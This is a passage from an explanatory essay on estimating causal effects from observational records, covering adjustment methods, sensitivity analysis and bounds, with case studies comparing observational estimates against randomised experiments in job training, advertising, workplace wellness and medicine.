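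average effect = sum over each x of P(X=x) × (E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, X=x])

When there are dozens of circumstances to compare, hardly any two people are alike in all of them, so analysts approximate this calculation. One method, matching, pairs each quitter with a similar stayer, often one who had the same estimated probability of quitting, called the propensity score.

Weighting uses the same score without forming pairs. It divides each count of satisfied quitters by the share of people who quit at that level of support, as in the inverse-probability weighting of survey replies. That gives 280 ÷ 0.8 + 30 ÷ 0.2 = 500 satisfied people out of 1,000, or 50%, the correct figure if everyone quit. The same calculation for stayers gives 60% if everyone stayed.

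Double machine learning uses one flexible model to predict people's outcomes from their circumstances and another to predict their choices. The analyst subtracts the predictions from the actual outcomes and choices, then estimates the effect of the choice from the relationship between the two sets of differences. Each person's predictions come from models trained on other people, so overfitting to that person's own data can't distort them. Small errors in the two models have little effect on the estimate.

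All of these methods assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and that the groups being compared overlap. *Causal Thinking for Decision Making on EHR* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023), a guide to using electronic health records, notes that analysts can use the data to test only the overlap assumption. If the data lack overlap, a more flexible model will not supply it.

### Fuller records and fewer comparisons

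Recording more circumstances makes it easier to believe that no confounder is missing. It also makes people's choices easier to predict, and overlap fails wherever the recorded circumstances make a choice certain. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) works out how these two assumptions conflict.

Strict overlap means that everyone's probability of making the choice lies between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η such as 0.1. Without it, estimates can become very imprecise. The smallest achievable variance includes the terms 1 ÷ e and 1 ÷ (1 − e), where e is the probability of the choice. These terms add up to 4 if half of a group makes the choice and to about 101 if 1% does, so the same precision takes about 25 times as many people in the second case.

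Strict overlap limits how well anyone can predict the choice. If η is 0.1, no model can be right more than 90% of the time. Strict overlap also limits how much the two groups can differ. If half of all workers quit and the recorded circumstances are uncorrelated within each group, the average difference between quitters and stayers can be at most about 2.7 ÷ √p standard deviations, where p is the number of circumstances. The limit is 0.27 for 100 circumstances and 0.027 for 10,000.

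Video from a body-worn camera could supply 10,000 details. The limit is no obstacle if most of them are unrelated to quitting or if a few underlying traits explain nearly all of them, but it is a serious one if thousands of them each add a little independent information about whether someone quits. At the extreme, a log that captured every reason for quitting would predict it perfectly, leaving no comparable people who stayed.

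Analysts often drop people whose choices were almost certain, but the result is then an average effect for the people left in the sample. Estimating the effect only on workers who quit is somewhat easier, because it requires that nobody was certain to quit but allows some workers to have been certain to stay.

### Adjustments that add bias

An analyst needs to adjust only for those reasons behind a choice that are also connected with the outcome. Adjusting for the wrong variable can bias the estimate, as the sports clinic example showed for colliders. In an example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, adjusting for a collider produces an estimate of −0.19 when the true effect is 0.20.

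Many analysts adjust for everything that was fixed before the choice. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that this can also introduce bias. For example, half of all workers might be ambitious and half, independently, anxious. Ambitious people quit more often, anxious people are less satisfied whether or not they quit, and quitting has no effect on satisfaction. Anyone with either trait sees a career counsellor before deciding whether to quit.

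A plain comparison of quitters and stayers would correctly find no effect. But among workers who saw a counsellor, all the unambitious ones are anxious, compared with half of the ambitious ones. Quitters in this group are therefore calmer than stayers, so quitting appears to make people more satisfied.

Adjusting for an instrument causes a different problem, which Judea Pearl analyses in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012). Suppose how much people exercise depends equally on their distance from a gym, chance, and their energy, which nobody records. Exercise has no effect on satisfaction, but energy raises it. Energy accounts for a third of the variation in exercise, so in a plain comparison a third of energy's effect appears to come from exercise. After adjusting for distance to the gym, energy accounts for half of the remaining variation, and the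 error grows to half of energy's effect. Pearl concludes that when some confounding remains, predicting the choice more accurately increases the bias. If a life log is missing a confounder, adjusting for details that explain the choice but not the outcome therefore makes the estimate worse.

Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, favour adjusting for every earlier circumstance that affects the choice, the outcome or both, except instruments. They would also include stand-ins for unrecorded common causes. Applying this rule takes knowledge the record may not contain. For example, many studies of physical activity measure obesity only once, at the start. Obesity may have made people less active, which would make it a confounder, or it may have resulted from years of inactivity, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the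 effect. Inoue and colleagues note that researchers sometimes report results both with and without the adjustment.

### Reasons recovered from doctors' notes

Doctors write down many of their reasons for choosing a treatment in free text, which analysts often ignore. In *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues (2022) searched the notes of 1,822 Stanford patients with prostate cancer and 749 with early lung cancer. They counted how often common terms appeared in each patient's notes and selected the terms that helped predict both treatment and survival. They then compared treatments with and without adjusting for those terms.

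The table shows the death rate after surgery divided by the rate after the alternative.

| Comparison | Standard data only | With terms from notes | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate: surgery or monitoring | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Prostate: surgery or radiation | 2.51 | 1.54 | no significant difference |
| Lung: surgery or radiation | 0.39 | 0.54 | radiation slightly better (58 patients) |

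In the prostate comparisons, the most useful terms were "bladder" and "urothelial" (relating to the lining of the bladder and urinary tract). Surgeons treating bladder cancer sometimes remove the prostate too, and a pathologist then finds an unsuspected tumour in it. These men counted as prostate patients who had chosen surgery, but they tended to be older and sicker than the others, which made surgery look deadly.

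The adjusted estimates are still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for surgery against monitoring runs from 0.55 to 2.21, so surgery might nearly halve the death rate or more than double it. The lung cancer estimate moved only part of the way towards the trial's result, and the estimate for radiation against monitoring in prostate cancer moved less clearly. Word counts also lose context. The method picked out "resident", which could mean a junior doctor or someone living in a care home. In Stanford HAI's *Using Clinical Text to Combat Selection Bias in Medical Research* (2021), Ross Shachter, one of the researchers, says they can reduce selection bias but not eliminate it.

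### Emulating a trial

The men with bladder cancer arguably didn't belong in the comparison, because no doctor had been choosing between surgery and monitoring for their prostate tumours. Analysts can avoid such mistakes through target trial emulation. They describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then reproduce each part of it as closely as the record allows.

Doutreligne and colleagues list five parts: the population, the intervention, the control, the outcome and the timing. In their example, the population is intensive-care patients with sepsis. The intervention is albumin, a blood protein, given with crystalloids, which are simple salt solutions. The control is crystalloids alone, and the outcome is death within 28 days. Treatment has to start within 24 hours of admission.

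Even defining the population can cause bias. Albumin is expensive, so hospitals may enter a billing code for sepsis whenever they use it, but enter the code for patients on crystalloids only in severe cases. An analyst who finds patients by their codes would then compare albumin patients of varying severity with crystalloid patients who were all very sick.

Timing causes another common error, immortal time bias. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital and 100 die before doctors have decided whether to give them a useless drug. The doctors give it to a random 450 of the remaining 900, and 10% of each group later die. If the analyst counts from arrival and treats everyone who never got the drug as a control, the death rate is 10% with the drug and 26% without it (145 of 550). The treated patients look better because they had to survive long enough to get the drug. If the analyst instead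 counts from the decision and includes only patients still alive then, the death rate is 10% in both groups.

The same care applies to life choices such as quitting a job. A trial of quitting might compare workers who leave within a given month with workers who stay through it, and measure both groups' satisfaction a year after the month begins. An analyst who compared people who had "ever quit" with everyone else would mix the effect of quitting with the effect of how long people had had to quit.

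The analyst still has to make some choices, such as whether to use a patient's last blood-pressure reading or the average. Doutreligne and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with each reasonable option. To check their methods, they also chose a question that randomised trials had already studied, the effect of albumin on deaths. The trials had found no average effect. Emulating a trial prevents design errors, but doctors still decided who got albumin, so the analyst has to adjust for their reasons.

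### Instruments, cut-offs and comparisons over time

Natural experiments can support causal inference even when the reasons for decisions weren't recorded. They use differences in choices that arose independently of people's circumstances, such as those produced by Levitt's coin or the assignment of defendants to judges.

Eligibility for a program can change whether some people take part but not others. In the US National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, researchers randomly chose which applicants were eligible for training, and eligible applicants could decline it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of the 6,133 eligible applicants took part, compared with 1% of the 3,090 ineligible applicants. If eligibility deterred nobody from taking part, then about 1% would take part regardless, 35% would never take part, and the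 remaining 64%, whom statisticians call compliers, would take part only if eligible.

As with Levitt's coin, dividing the effect of eligibility on earnings by 0.64 gives the average effect of training on compliers only. Jin and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the compliers in a new group of applicants, and that a different instrument would have different compliers. For example, lower fees might draw different people into the same course than a shorter journey would.

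Data can sometimes show that the instrument doesn't affect the outcome only through the choice, as assumed. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives formulas for the average outcomes of compliers, and these can produce impossible numbers. Suppose 30% of people quit and are satisfied without encouragement, but only 25% do so with it. If encouragement affected satisfaction only by persuading some people to quit, the second figure couldn't be lower than the first, so at least one assumption must be false. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumptions true.

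A weak instrument, which changes few people's choices, also makes the usual confidence interval unreliable, because the estimate is a ratio with a small and uncertain denominator. Ding recommends testing each possible effect, b, separately. The analyst subtracts b from the outcome of everyone who made the choice, then checks whether outcomes still differ between the groups formed by the instrument. The confidence interval contains every b that leaves no significant difference. With a very weak instrument, it can include every number, which correctly shows that the data contain little information about the effect.

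Cut-offs produce another kind of natural experiment. If a college gives a grant to applicants who score at least 60, those who score 59 and 60 should be nearly alike. Suppose that 50% of applicants just below the cut-off enrol, compared with 80% just above it, and that later earnings are £60 a month higher just above it. Dividing £60 by the 0.3 difference in enrolment gives an estimated effect of enrolling of £200 a month. This estimate applies to people with scores near 60 who enrolled because of the grant, and may be wrong for someone who scored 90. The method assumes that average earnings would have changed smoothly around 60 without the grant. That assumption fails if examiners raise favoured applicants' scores to 60, or if a score of 60 also brings another benefit.

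Analysts can also compare changes over time between groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If average satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.8 in a region that introduces a four-day week and from 5.5 to 5.9 in a neighbouring region, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Lasting differences between the regions cancel out. The result is the average effect in the region that made the change, assuming that satisfaction there would otherwise have risen by the same 0.4 points as in the neighbouring region.

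This assumption is doubtful for personal decisions because people often act at a low point. If workers quit when a bad spell at work has cut their satisfaction from 6 to 4, and the spell would have ended anyway, their recovery to 6 looks like a two-point benefit of quitting. Comparing them with stayers whose satisfaction remained at 6 gives the same wrong answer.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

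When no natural experiment is available, an analyst can ask how much hidden confounding would overturn a result. In the classic case, the statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, a hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain this. Even if only people with the gene got lung cancer, the ratio of risk between smokers and non-smokers couldn't be larger than the ratio of how common the gene was in each group. The gene would also have to be absent in at least eight out of nine non-smokers.

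Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this kind of reasoning into a single number, the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A hidden confounder could fully explain an observed risk ratio if, after accounting for the recorded circumstances, it were linked to both the choice and the outcome by risk ratios at least as large as a number called the E-value. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents*, a study in Kenya and Nigeria, found a risk ratio of 2.26, which gives an E-value of 3.95. The E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval is 2.55.

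Readers have to judge the E-value against confounders that might really exist. The researchers couldn't include friends' smoking in their main analysis, and having friends who smoke could plausibly make teenagers several times more likely both to breathe smoke and to try tobacco. In the job example, quitters are 62 ÷ 48 = 1.29 times as likely to be satisfied as stayers, so the E-value is 1.9. Support is four times as common among quitters and about doubles the chance of being satisfied, which is more than enough to explain the gap.

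The marginal sensitivity model limits a hidden confounder's influence on the choice alone. Jin and colleagues define it by a number, Λ, such that

1/Λ ≤ (odds of the choice given X and the confounder) ÷ (odds given X alone) ≤ Λ

The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. In the job example, half of all workers quit, so the overall odds are 1. The odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for workers with support and 1/4 for those without. Both differ from the overall odds by a factor of 4, so Λ is 4. An analyst who has no data on support would try several values of Λ and calculate the range of average effects that fit the record under each.

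| Λ | Average effect of quitting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 (no unmeasured confounding) | +14 |
| 1.2 | +6 to +21 |
| 1.5 | −4 to +28 |
| 4 | −29 to +46 |
| No limit | −43 to +57 |

The apparent benefit could disappear once Λ reaches about 1.37, so even a fairly weak confounder could account for it. To decide which values are realistic, Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded circumstance in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds change. In data on preschool enrolment, excluding the most extreme 5% of children, leaving out a child's sex changed the odds by a factor of up to about 1.5, and leaving out family income by up to about 3.6. The calibration assumes that the missing confounder is no stronger than the recorded ones, which nobody can check.

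### Choosing a policy despite hidden confounding

A range of possible effects doesn't by itself determine what to do. Jin and colleagues study two rules, each of which chooses by considering worst cases:

- The max-min welfare rule compares the worst possible average outcome under each option and picks the option whose worst case is better.
- The max-min improvement rule starts from a default, such as no treatment, and departs from it only if the worst possible result of treating is better than the best possible result of the default.

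With Λ at 4 in the job example, between 39% and 76% of workers would be satisfied if everyone quit, and between 30% and 68% if everyone stayed. The welfare rule selects quitting because its lowest possible rate is higher (39% against 30%), although quitting actually lowers satisfaction by 10 points. The rule guards against the worst outcome but doesn't guarantee choosing the better option. The improvement rule correctly keeps people in their jobs, because the lowest possible rate for quitting (39%) is below the highest for staying (68%). But if quitting had been the default, the same rule would have selected quitting for everyone.

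Jin and colleagues applied both rules to the job-training data, using actual participation instead of eligibility. When Λ is 1, both rules select nearly everyone for training. At 1.5 and above, the improvement rule selects almost nobody, while the welfare rule narrows more gradually. When Λ is 2, the welfare rule selects people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. At 2.5 and above, it selects only about 4.6% of applicants.

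They also used the random eligibility to calibrate Λ, which gave 2.5 for the improvement rule and 4.5 for the welfare rule. At those values, each rule would offer training to at most about one applicant in twenty. An earlier method that relied on the instrument would have trained 96%. Protecting against hidden confounding can therefore leave most people without a programme that might have helped them.

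In a simulation where the true effects were known, the improvement rule also became too cautious at the larger values of Λ tested, and did worse than the welfare rule. It produced the best average outcomes when Λ was set to about 2.7, even though the true Λ was about 4.5.

The preschool data covered 3,826 children, some of them in Head Start, an American programme for low-income families. A rule based on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding would have sent no child to Head Start. With Λ at 3.6, the welfare rule assigned a disadvantaged group to Head Start and most other children to no preschool. Jin and colleagues consider this an improvement because it fits the programme's mission. That fit makes the policy easier to defend, but it isn't evidence that the children would learn more.

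When the ranges are too wide to justify requiring or refusing treatment, Jin and colleagues suggest letting people choose, since they may know something that isn't in the record. This is sensible if people tend to choose treatment when they would gain from it but, like the argument from choice, it assumes that they can foresee those gains and are free to choose.

Liao and colleagues add information instead of widening the range. They combine several datasets that contain instruments, indirect measurements of the hidden confounder, or negative controls. A negative control is a variable that shares the confounder but has no causal link with the choice or the outcome under study. For instance, if people who get a flu vaccine also die less often before the flu season starts, the vaccine can't be the reason. The method uses these variables to correct the estimates, then chooses the policy with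 the best worst case. The worst case covers random error and thin data, but not the possibility that an instrument or control is invalid. The evidence so far consists of mathematical guarantees and numerical experiments.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a third approach, which uses many models of the world that all fit the record but rest on different assumptions about hidden confounders. The more the models' predictions about an action differ, the more cautiously the algorithm treats that action. This works only if at least one of the models is close to the truth.

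*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for sequences of decisions, assuming a limit on hidden confounding again produces a range of values for each policy. The range can widen quickly as the number of decisions grows, because off-policy evaluation multiplies weights over every step. A confounder that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2 at each of 20 decisions could distort the weight of one patient's history by a factor of up to about 38 (1.2²⁰).

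### Manski's bounds

The last row of the Λ table is the range found earlier by letting the missing outcomes take any possible value. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds, starting with a paper in 1990. For an outcome that is either 0% or 100%, the width of the range is

share who stayed × 100 + share who quit × 100 = 100 points

The range is therefore always 100 points wide, no matter how many people are in the record, and it always includes zero. Analysts can narrow it by adding assumptions one at a time, so readers can see the effect of each.

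For example, the analyst might assume that quitters would be at least as satisfied as stayers whether everyone quit or everyone stayed. Of the stayers, 48% are satisfied, so at least 48% of all workers would be satisfied if everyone stayed. Of the quitters, 62% are satisfied, so at most 62% of all workers would be satisfied if everyone quit. The effect can then be at most 62 − 48 = +14 points, which narrows the range from [−43, +57] to [−43, +14], still including the true effect of −10. The assumption would be wrong if people mostly quit because they were miserable and would have stayed miserable in their jobs.

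If we instead assume that quitting never makes anyone less satisfied, the range is 0 to +57. In this example, the true value is outside that range, and no one could detect the mistake from the four counts.

The analyst could also assume that every worker chose an option at least as good for them as the alternative. Quitting then did not harm those who quit, so its average effect on them is between 0 and +62 points. It would not have helped those who stayed, so its average effect on them is between −48 and 0 points. The average effect across all 1,000 workers is therefore between −24 and +31 points, so even under this assumption the record does not show whether quitting raises or lowers satisfaction on average.

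## How observational estimates compare with experiments

Researchers can test observational methods when an experiment has measured the same effect. They set aside the randomised control group, compare the treated people with others who went untreated for reasons other than random assignment, and check how close the resulting estimate is to the experiment's.

### Job training

The best-known test uses the National Supported Work programme of the 1970s, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The men eligible were former addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The programme assigned places by lottery. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) kept the trained group but replaced the randomised controls with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID)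 and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He then applied the methods economists used at the time.

The table gives some of his estimates of how much training raised men's earnings in 1978. They come from *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), which reproduces his results and reanalyses the data.

| Method | Randomised controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
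| Plain comparison | +$886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | +$798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Change in earnings since 1975 | +$847 | +$425 | +$1,714 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded, including 1975 earnings | +$662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly matters with randomised controls, but it can turn an estimated gain into a loss when the comparison group comes from the survey samples. The trained men earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men, and they were far less likely to be married. Some estimates were close to the experimental result, but an analyst without the experiment would not have known which ones to trust, and tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little guidance. LaLonde concluded that evaluations of this kind may contain "large and unknown biases".

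In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba published a much more hopeful reply. They recovered LaLonde's data on men from old computer tapes and kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known, including 185 of the 297 trainees. In this smaller group, the experimental estimate of the effect of training was $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to find survey respondents who resembled the trainees, discarded the rest, and got estimates close to that figure.

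Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with newer methods, including double machine learning. With the CPS men, every method that adjusted for the men's circumstances gave a positive estimate, and several were near $1,794. After Imbens and Xu removed people who had no counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around the new experimental benchmark of $1,911. With the PSID men, the experimental benchmark after the same trimming was $306, but all the observational estimates were negative, although the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the estimates were negative too.

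So the success with the CPS may have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test, which estimates a treatment's "effect" on something it can't have changed, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training. With randomised controls, the estimate was close to zero, as it should be. With controls from either survey, every method produced a large negative estimate, even after trimming. The main analysis also adjusts for 1975 earnings, which may remove some of this bias, but the test gives no reason to believe it removes all of it.

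A correct average can also hide errors about individuals. Imbens and Xu estimated the average effect of training on men who shared each trainee's recorded circumstances. The estimates from the experiment ranged from −$236 to $3,817. Those from the full CPS sample ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative, although their average was about right. Anyone using the CPS estimates to advise particular men would have turned away many who stood to gain. Trimming brought the two sets of estimates closer but didn't make them match.

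Smith (2000) thinks economists drew the wrong lesson from LaLonde and spent too much time on the choice of method and too little on the quality of the data. For example, LaLonde's comparison groups came from different labour markets than the trainees. If jobs were scarcer in the trainees' cities, adjusting for age and schooling would not account for the difference.

### Advertising on Facebook

Poor data is a less obvious explanation when a company knows thousands of facts about each person. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments that began on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment had over seven million users. Facebook randomly assigned each user to a test group, which could be shown the advertisement, or a control group, which could not.

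In the median experiment, about 77% of the test group saw the advertisement. To imitate an ordinary campaign with no control group, the researchers compared these users with those in the test group who hadn't seen it. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past activity, earlier purchases and Facebook's prediction of how likely each user was to respond.

They measured lift, the extra responses an advertisement causes, as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway. The table shows the median lift for three kinds of response. The version of *Close Enough?* published in *Marketing Science* gives the same figures.

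| Response | Experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose 100 people who saw an advertisement would have bought a pair of shoes anyway, the seller makes £10 per pair, and the advertisement costs £100. A lift of 24% would bring in £240, for a profit of £140. A lift of 5% would bring in £50, so the seller would lose £50.

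The medians often understate the errors in individual campaigns. For double machine learning, the typical gap between the two estimates of lift was 115 percentage points for early responses, 103 for middle ones and 57 for late ones. Adjustment did help, since both methods beat a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users about four times out of five. They also did better in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, though the errors were still large in the new-customer campaigns.

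Gordon and colleagues believe this is more a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each time a user opens a page, advertisers compete in an auction. Facebook weighs their bids, the quality of each advertisement and the predicted chance that the user will respond. The winning advertisement therefore tends to reach people who are already likely to buy. The predictions and competing bids change constantly, and Facebook didn't keep them for every auction. The researchers had detailed data on each user but lacked many of the details that determined which advertisements the user saw.

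Users also influenced the selection by logging in and scrolling down, but a platform's auction determined most of it, so the study is an imperfect guide to decisions people make for themselves. Everything the auction used existed as data at some point, whereas someone may never express their reasons for leaving a marriage. Gordon and colleagues describe one researcher, Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept the details of each bid and obtained an estimate that matched an experiment. This is only one success, but it is consistent with their diagnosis.

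The advertisers in the study had all chosen to run experiments, so results for other advertisers might differ. All three researchers worked for Facebook, two of them for three hours a week so that they could use the data. This seems unlikely to have biased them towards finding the company's records inadequate, although Facebook does offer advertisers the experiments that the paper recommends.

### A workplace wellness programme

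In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019), employees at the University of Illinois did choose for themselves whether to take part. The researchers designed a two-year programme of health screening, an annual questionnaire about health risks, and activities such as classes on managing chronic disease. They invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 enrolled. They offered the programme to 3,300 of these, chosen by lottery, along with paid time off and rewards for completing it. The other 1,534 could not take part.

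In the year before the programme began, people who later participated had spent $1,384 less on medical care than those who did not, or about $115 a month. They were also more likely to have used the campus gyms and entered running events. Comparing the two groups would therefore have shown savings even if the programme had no effect. When Jones and colleagues made this comparison, as most earlier studies had done, their estimate of the savings agreed with those studies. The 99% confidence interval for their estimate based on the lottery did not include the observational estimate.

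Employees assigned to the programme by lottery did not differ significantly from the control group in medical spending, sick leave, gym visits or self-reported health, either in the first year or up to 30 months after the lottery. *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program*, a summary of early results from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports average medical spending of $566 a month for employees in the programme and $562 in the control group. The programme did increase the number of people who had a health screening. The confidence intervals for spending and absence ruled out 84% of the effects reported in 112 earlier studies.

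Adjusting for many recorded characteristics did not remove the bias towards finding health benefits. Participants had been more likely than other employees to take sick leave before the programme and less likely to work more than 50 hours a week, so they weren't simply the healthier employees. An analyst who recorded only sick leave might have expected a bias against finding benefits.

The Illinois study covered one employer, but Jones and colleagues cite a trial by Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker that assigned whole worksites by lottery. It also found no effect on medical spending or employment outcomes after 18 months. That design would have captured benefits that spread between colleagues, so such spillovers probably don't explain the disappointing result in Illinois.

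### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In medicine, a famous disagreement between observational and experimental estimates concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. The Nurses' Health Study, which has followed American nurses since 1976, found that the rate of coronary heart disease was roughly 40% lower among women taking hormones than among women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to take oestrogen with progestin or a placebo, and stopped this trial in 2002, after about five years. In the final figures, the rate of heart disease was 24% higher with hormones than with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from no increase to a 54% increase.

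Many researchers blamed healthy-user bias. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues showed that much of the disagreement could instead come from the usual analysis comparing current hormone users, many of whom had been taking hormones for years, with non-users. They reanalyzed the nurses' records as a series of trials. Each trial compared women who had just started taking hormones with similar women who had not, and counted heart disease from that moment, whether or not the women later stopped or started.

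Suppose that two groups of 1,000 women each include 20 who will have a heart attack within ten years, with or without hormones. In the group not taking hormones, two of the 20 have it in the first year. In the other group, hormones bring some of the attacks forward, so 12 have it in the first year. Both groups have 20 heart attacks over ten years, but an analyst who starts counting in the second year finds eight among the women on hormones and 18 among the others. Hormones then appear to more than halve the risk, because the comparison leaves out the women they harmed in the first year.

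In the nurses' data, starting hormones multiplied the rate of heart disease by an estimated 1.42 over the first two years and by 0.96 over the whole follow-up. The trial had also found the greatest excess risk in the first year. The reanalysis is consistent with the trial but doesn't independently confirm it, because the 95% confidence interval for the first two years runs from 0.92 to 2.20 and Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result before they started.

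The women in the two studies also differed. Those in the trial were 63 on average, and many were more than ten years past the menopause, whereas nurses usually started hormones sooner. In the reanalysis, hormones multiplied the rate by 0.84 in women who started within ten years of the menopause and by 1.12 in those who started later, a difference that chance could explain. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since the menopause and length of follow-up could account for most of the conflict between the two studies. If they are right, part of the apparent failure of observational research came from comparing answers to different questions.

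### Drug trials repeated in insurance records

One reanalysis can't show how often this approach works. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which published its main results in 2023, tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using three American insurance claims databases. According to Heyard and colleagues in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the project chose trials that were relevant to drug regulators and looked feasible to emulate. The claims had to contain usable information on the treatments, the main outcome and patients' eligibility.

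The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could emulate closely, but they chose those 16 after seeing the results. A correlation shows only that larger effects in the trials tended to go with larger effects in the emulations. If a method halved every true effect on the scale used, the correlation would still be 1.

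*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was lower in this broader set, at 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. On average, the emulations neither overstated nor understated the benefit of treatment. In 83% of the pairs, the emulated effect was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the trial's. That standard is generous, because if a trial found that a drug halved the death rate, any emulated reduction from 28% to 65% would meet it. The two results and their confidence intervals fell on the same side of "no effect" in only half the pairs.

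An earlier analysis, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found close agreement on average but large differences in many individual comparisons. It drew on 29 reviews that compared ordinary observational studies of drugs with trials. The median ratio between their results was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed extreme differences, and in 17.6% the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. A doctor deciding about one drug therefore can't rely on the average agreement.

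Knowing the trial results beforehand may also have helped the emulations match them. Every emulation in Wang and colleagues' review came after the trial it imitated, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered their plans. Researchers who got a poor match could have changed their method or left the result unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before the trials. Those studies tended to exaggerate benefits markedly, and the ratio between the two sets of mortality results was 1.31. The review covered only 16 treatments, and most of the studies did not imitate a trial's design, so foreknowledge is only one possible reason the emulations matched trials more closely.

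### Where observational estimates succeed

The successful comparisons tend to involve people who faced similar alternatives. Two patients who receive rival drugs for the same illness have both seen a doctor who thought they needed treatment. LaLonde's survey men, by contrast, mostly had steady jobs and no use for a training scheme. Wang and colleagues did not find that emulations agreed more closely with their trials when the alternative was better matched. However, they rated the match as poor in only three of the 106 pairs, which gave them little evidence about how a poor match affects agreement.

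An analyst with a record of life choices can sometimes compare people who made similar choices. People who moved to one city for work probably have more in common with people who moved to another than with people who stayed at home. Comparing the two groups of movers would remove some of the confounding, but it could only help someone choose between the cities, not decide whether to leave home.

A clear starting time matters as well. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of whether patients with kidney failure should begin dialysis early or late. Like the trial, the emulation found almost no difference in deaths. When the researchers analysed the same kind of records in conventional ways, without properly aligning the start of follow-up, the association reversed. This is the easiest kind of failure to fix, because getting the starting time right requires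 care but no extra knowledge of the patients.

The reasons behind the choice are much harder to recover. Imbens and Xu give an encouraging example from a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which researchers used to study how prize size affects later earnings. Winners of large and small prizes differed slightly, perhaps because some people bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. But prize size was already mostly random, and six years of earnings from before the win helped the researchers adjust for the remaining differences. Placebo tests found no sign of remaining bias.

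Some mismatches come from the trial's design. Heyard and colleagues found that three features explained much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data don't show it; a requirement that patients stop an existing drug when they joined the trial; and effects that took a long time to appear. Delayed effects were also associated with poorer agreement in the larger review by Wang and colleagues, but their final statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Nobody can yet predict reliably from an emulation's design whether its answer will be right.

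The better medical results also can't be assumed to hold for decisions about how to live. Wang and colleagues left out interventions involving behaviour, lifestyle, education or money because these are hard to define and measure in ordinary records, and 99 of their 106 pairs concerned drugs. The observational estimate was wrong for the Illinois programme, which is closer to an everyday choice.

### How good a standard is an experiment?

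Some of the disagreement may come from the experiments. LaLonde's benchmark of $886 had a standard error of $476, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. The benchmark also depends on which men from the experiment are included. It was $1,794 in the sample Dehejia and Wahba selected, and $306 in the sample Imbens and Xu later trimmed to match the PSID. An observational estimate of $900 would look accurate against LaLonde's benchmark but far too low against Dehejia and Wahba's.

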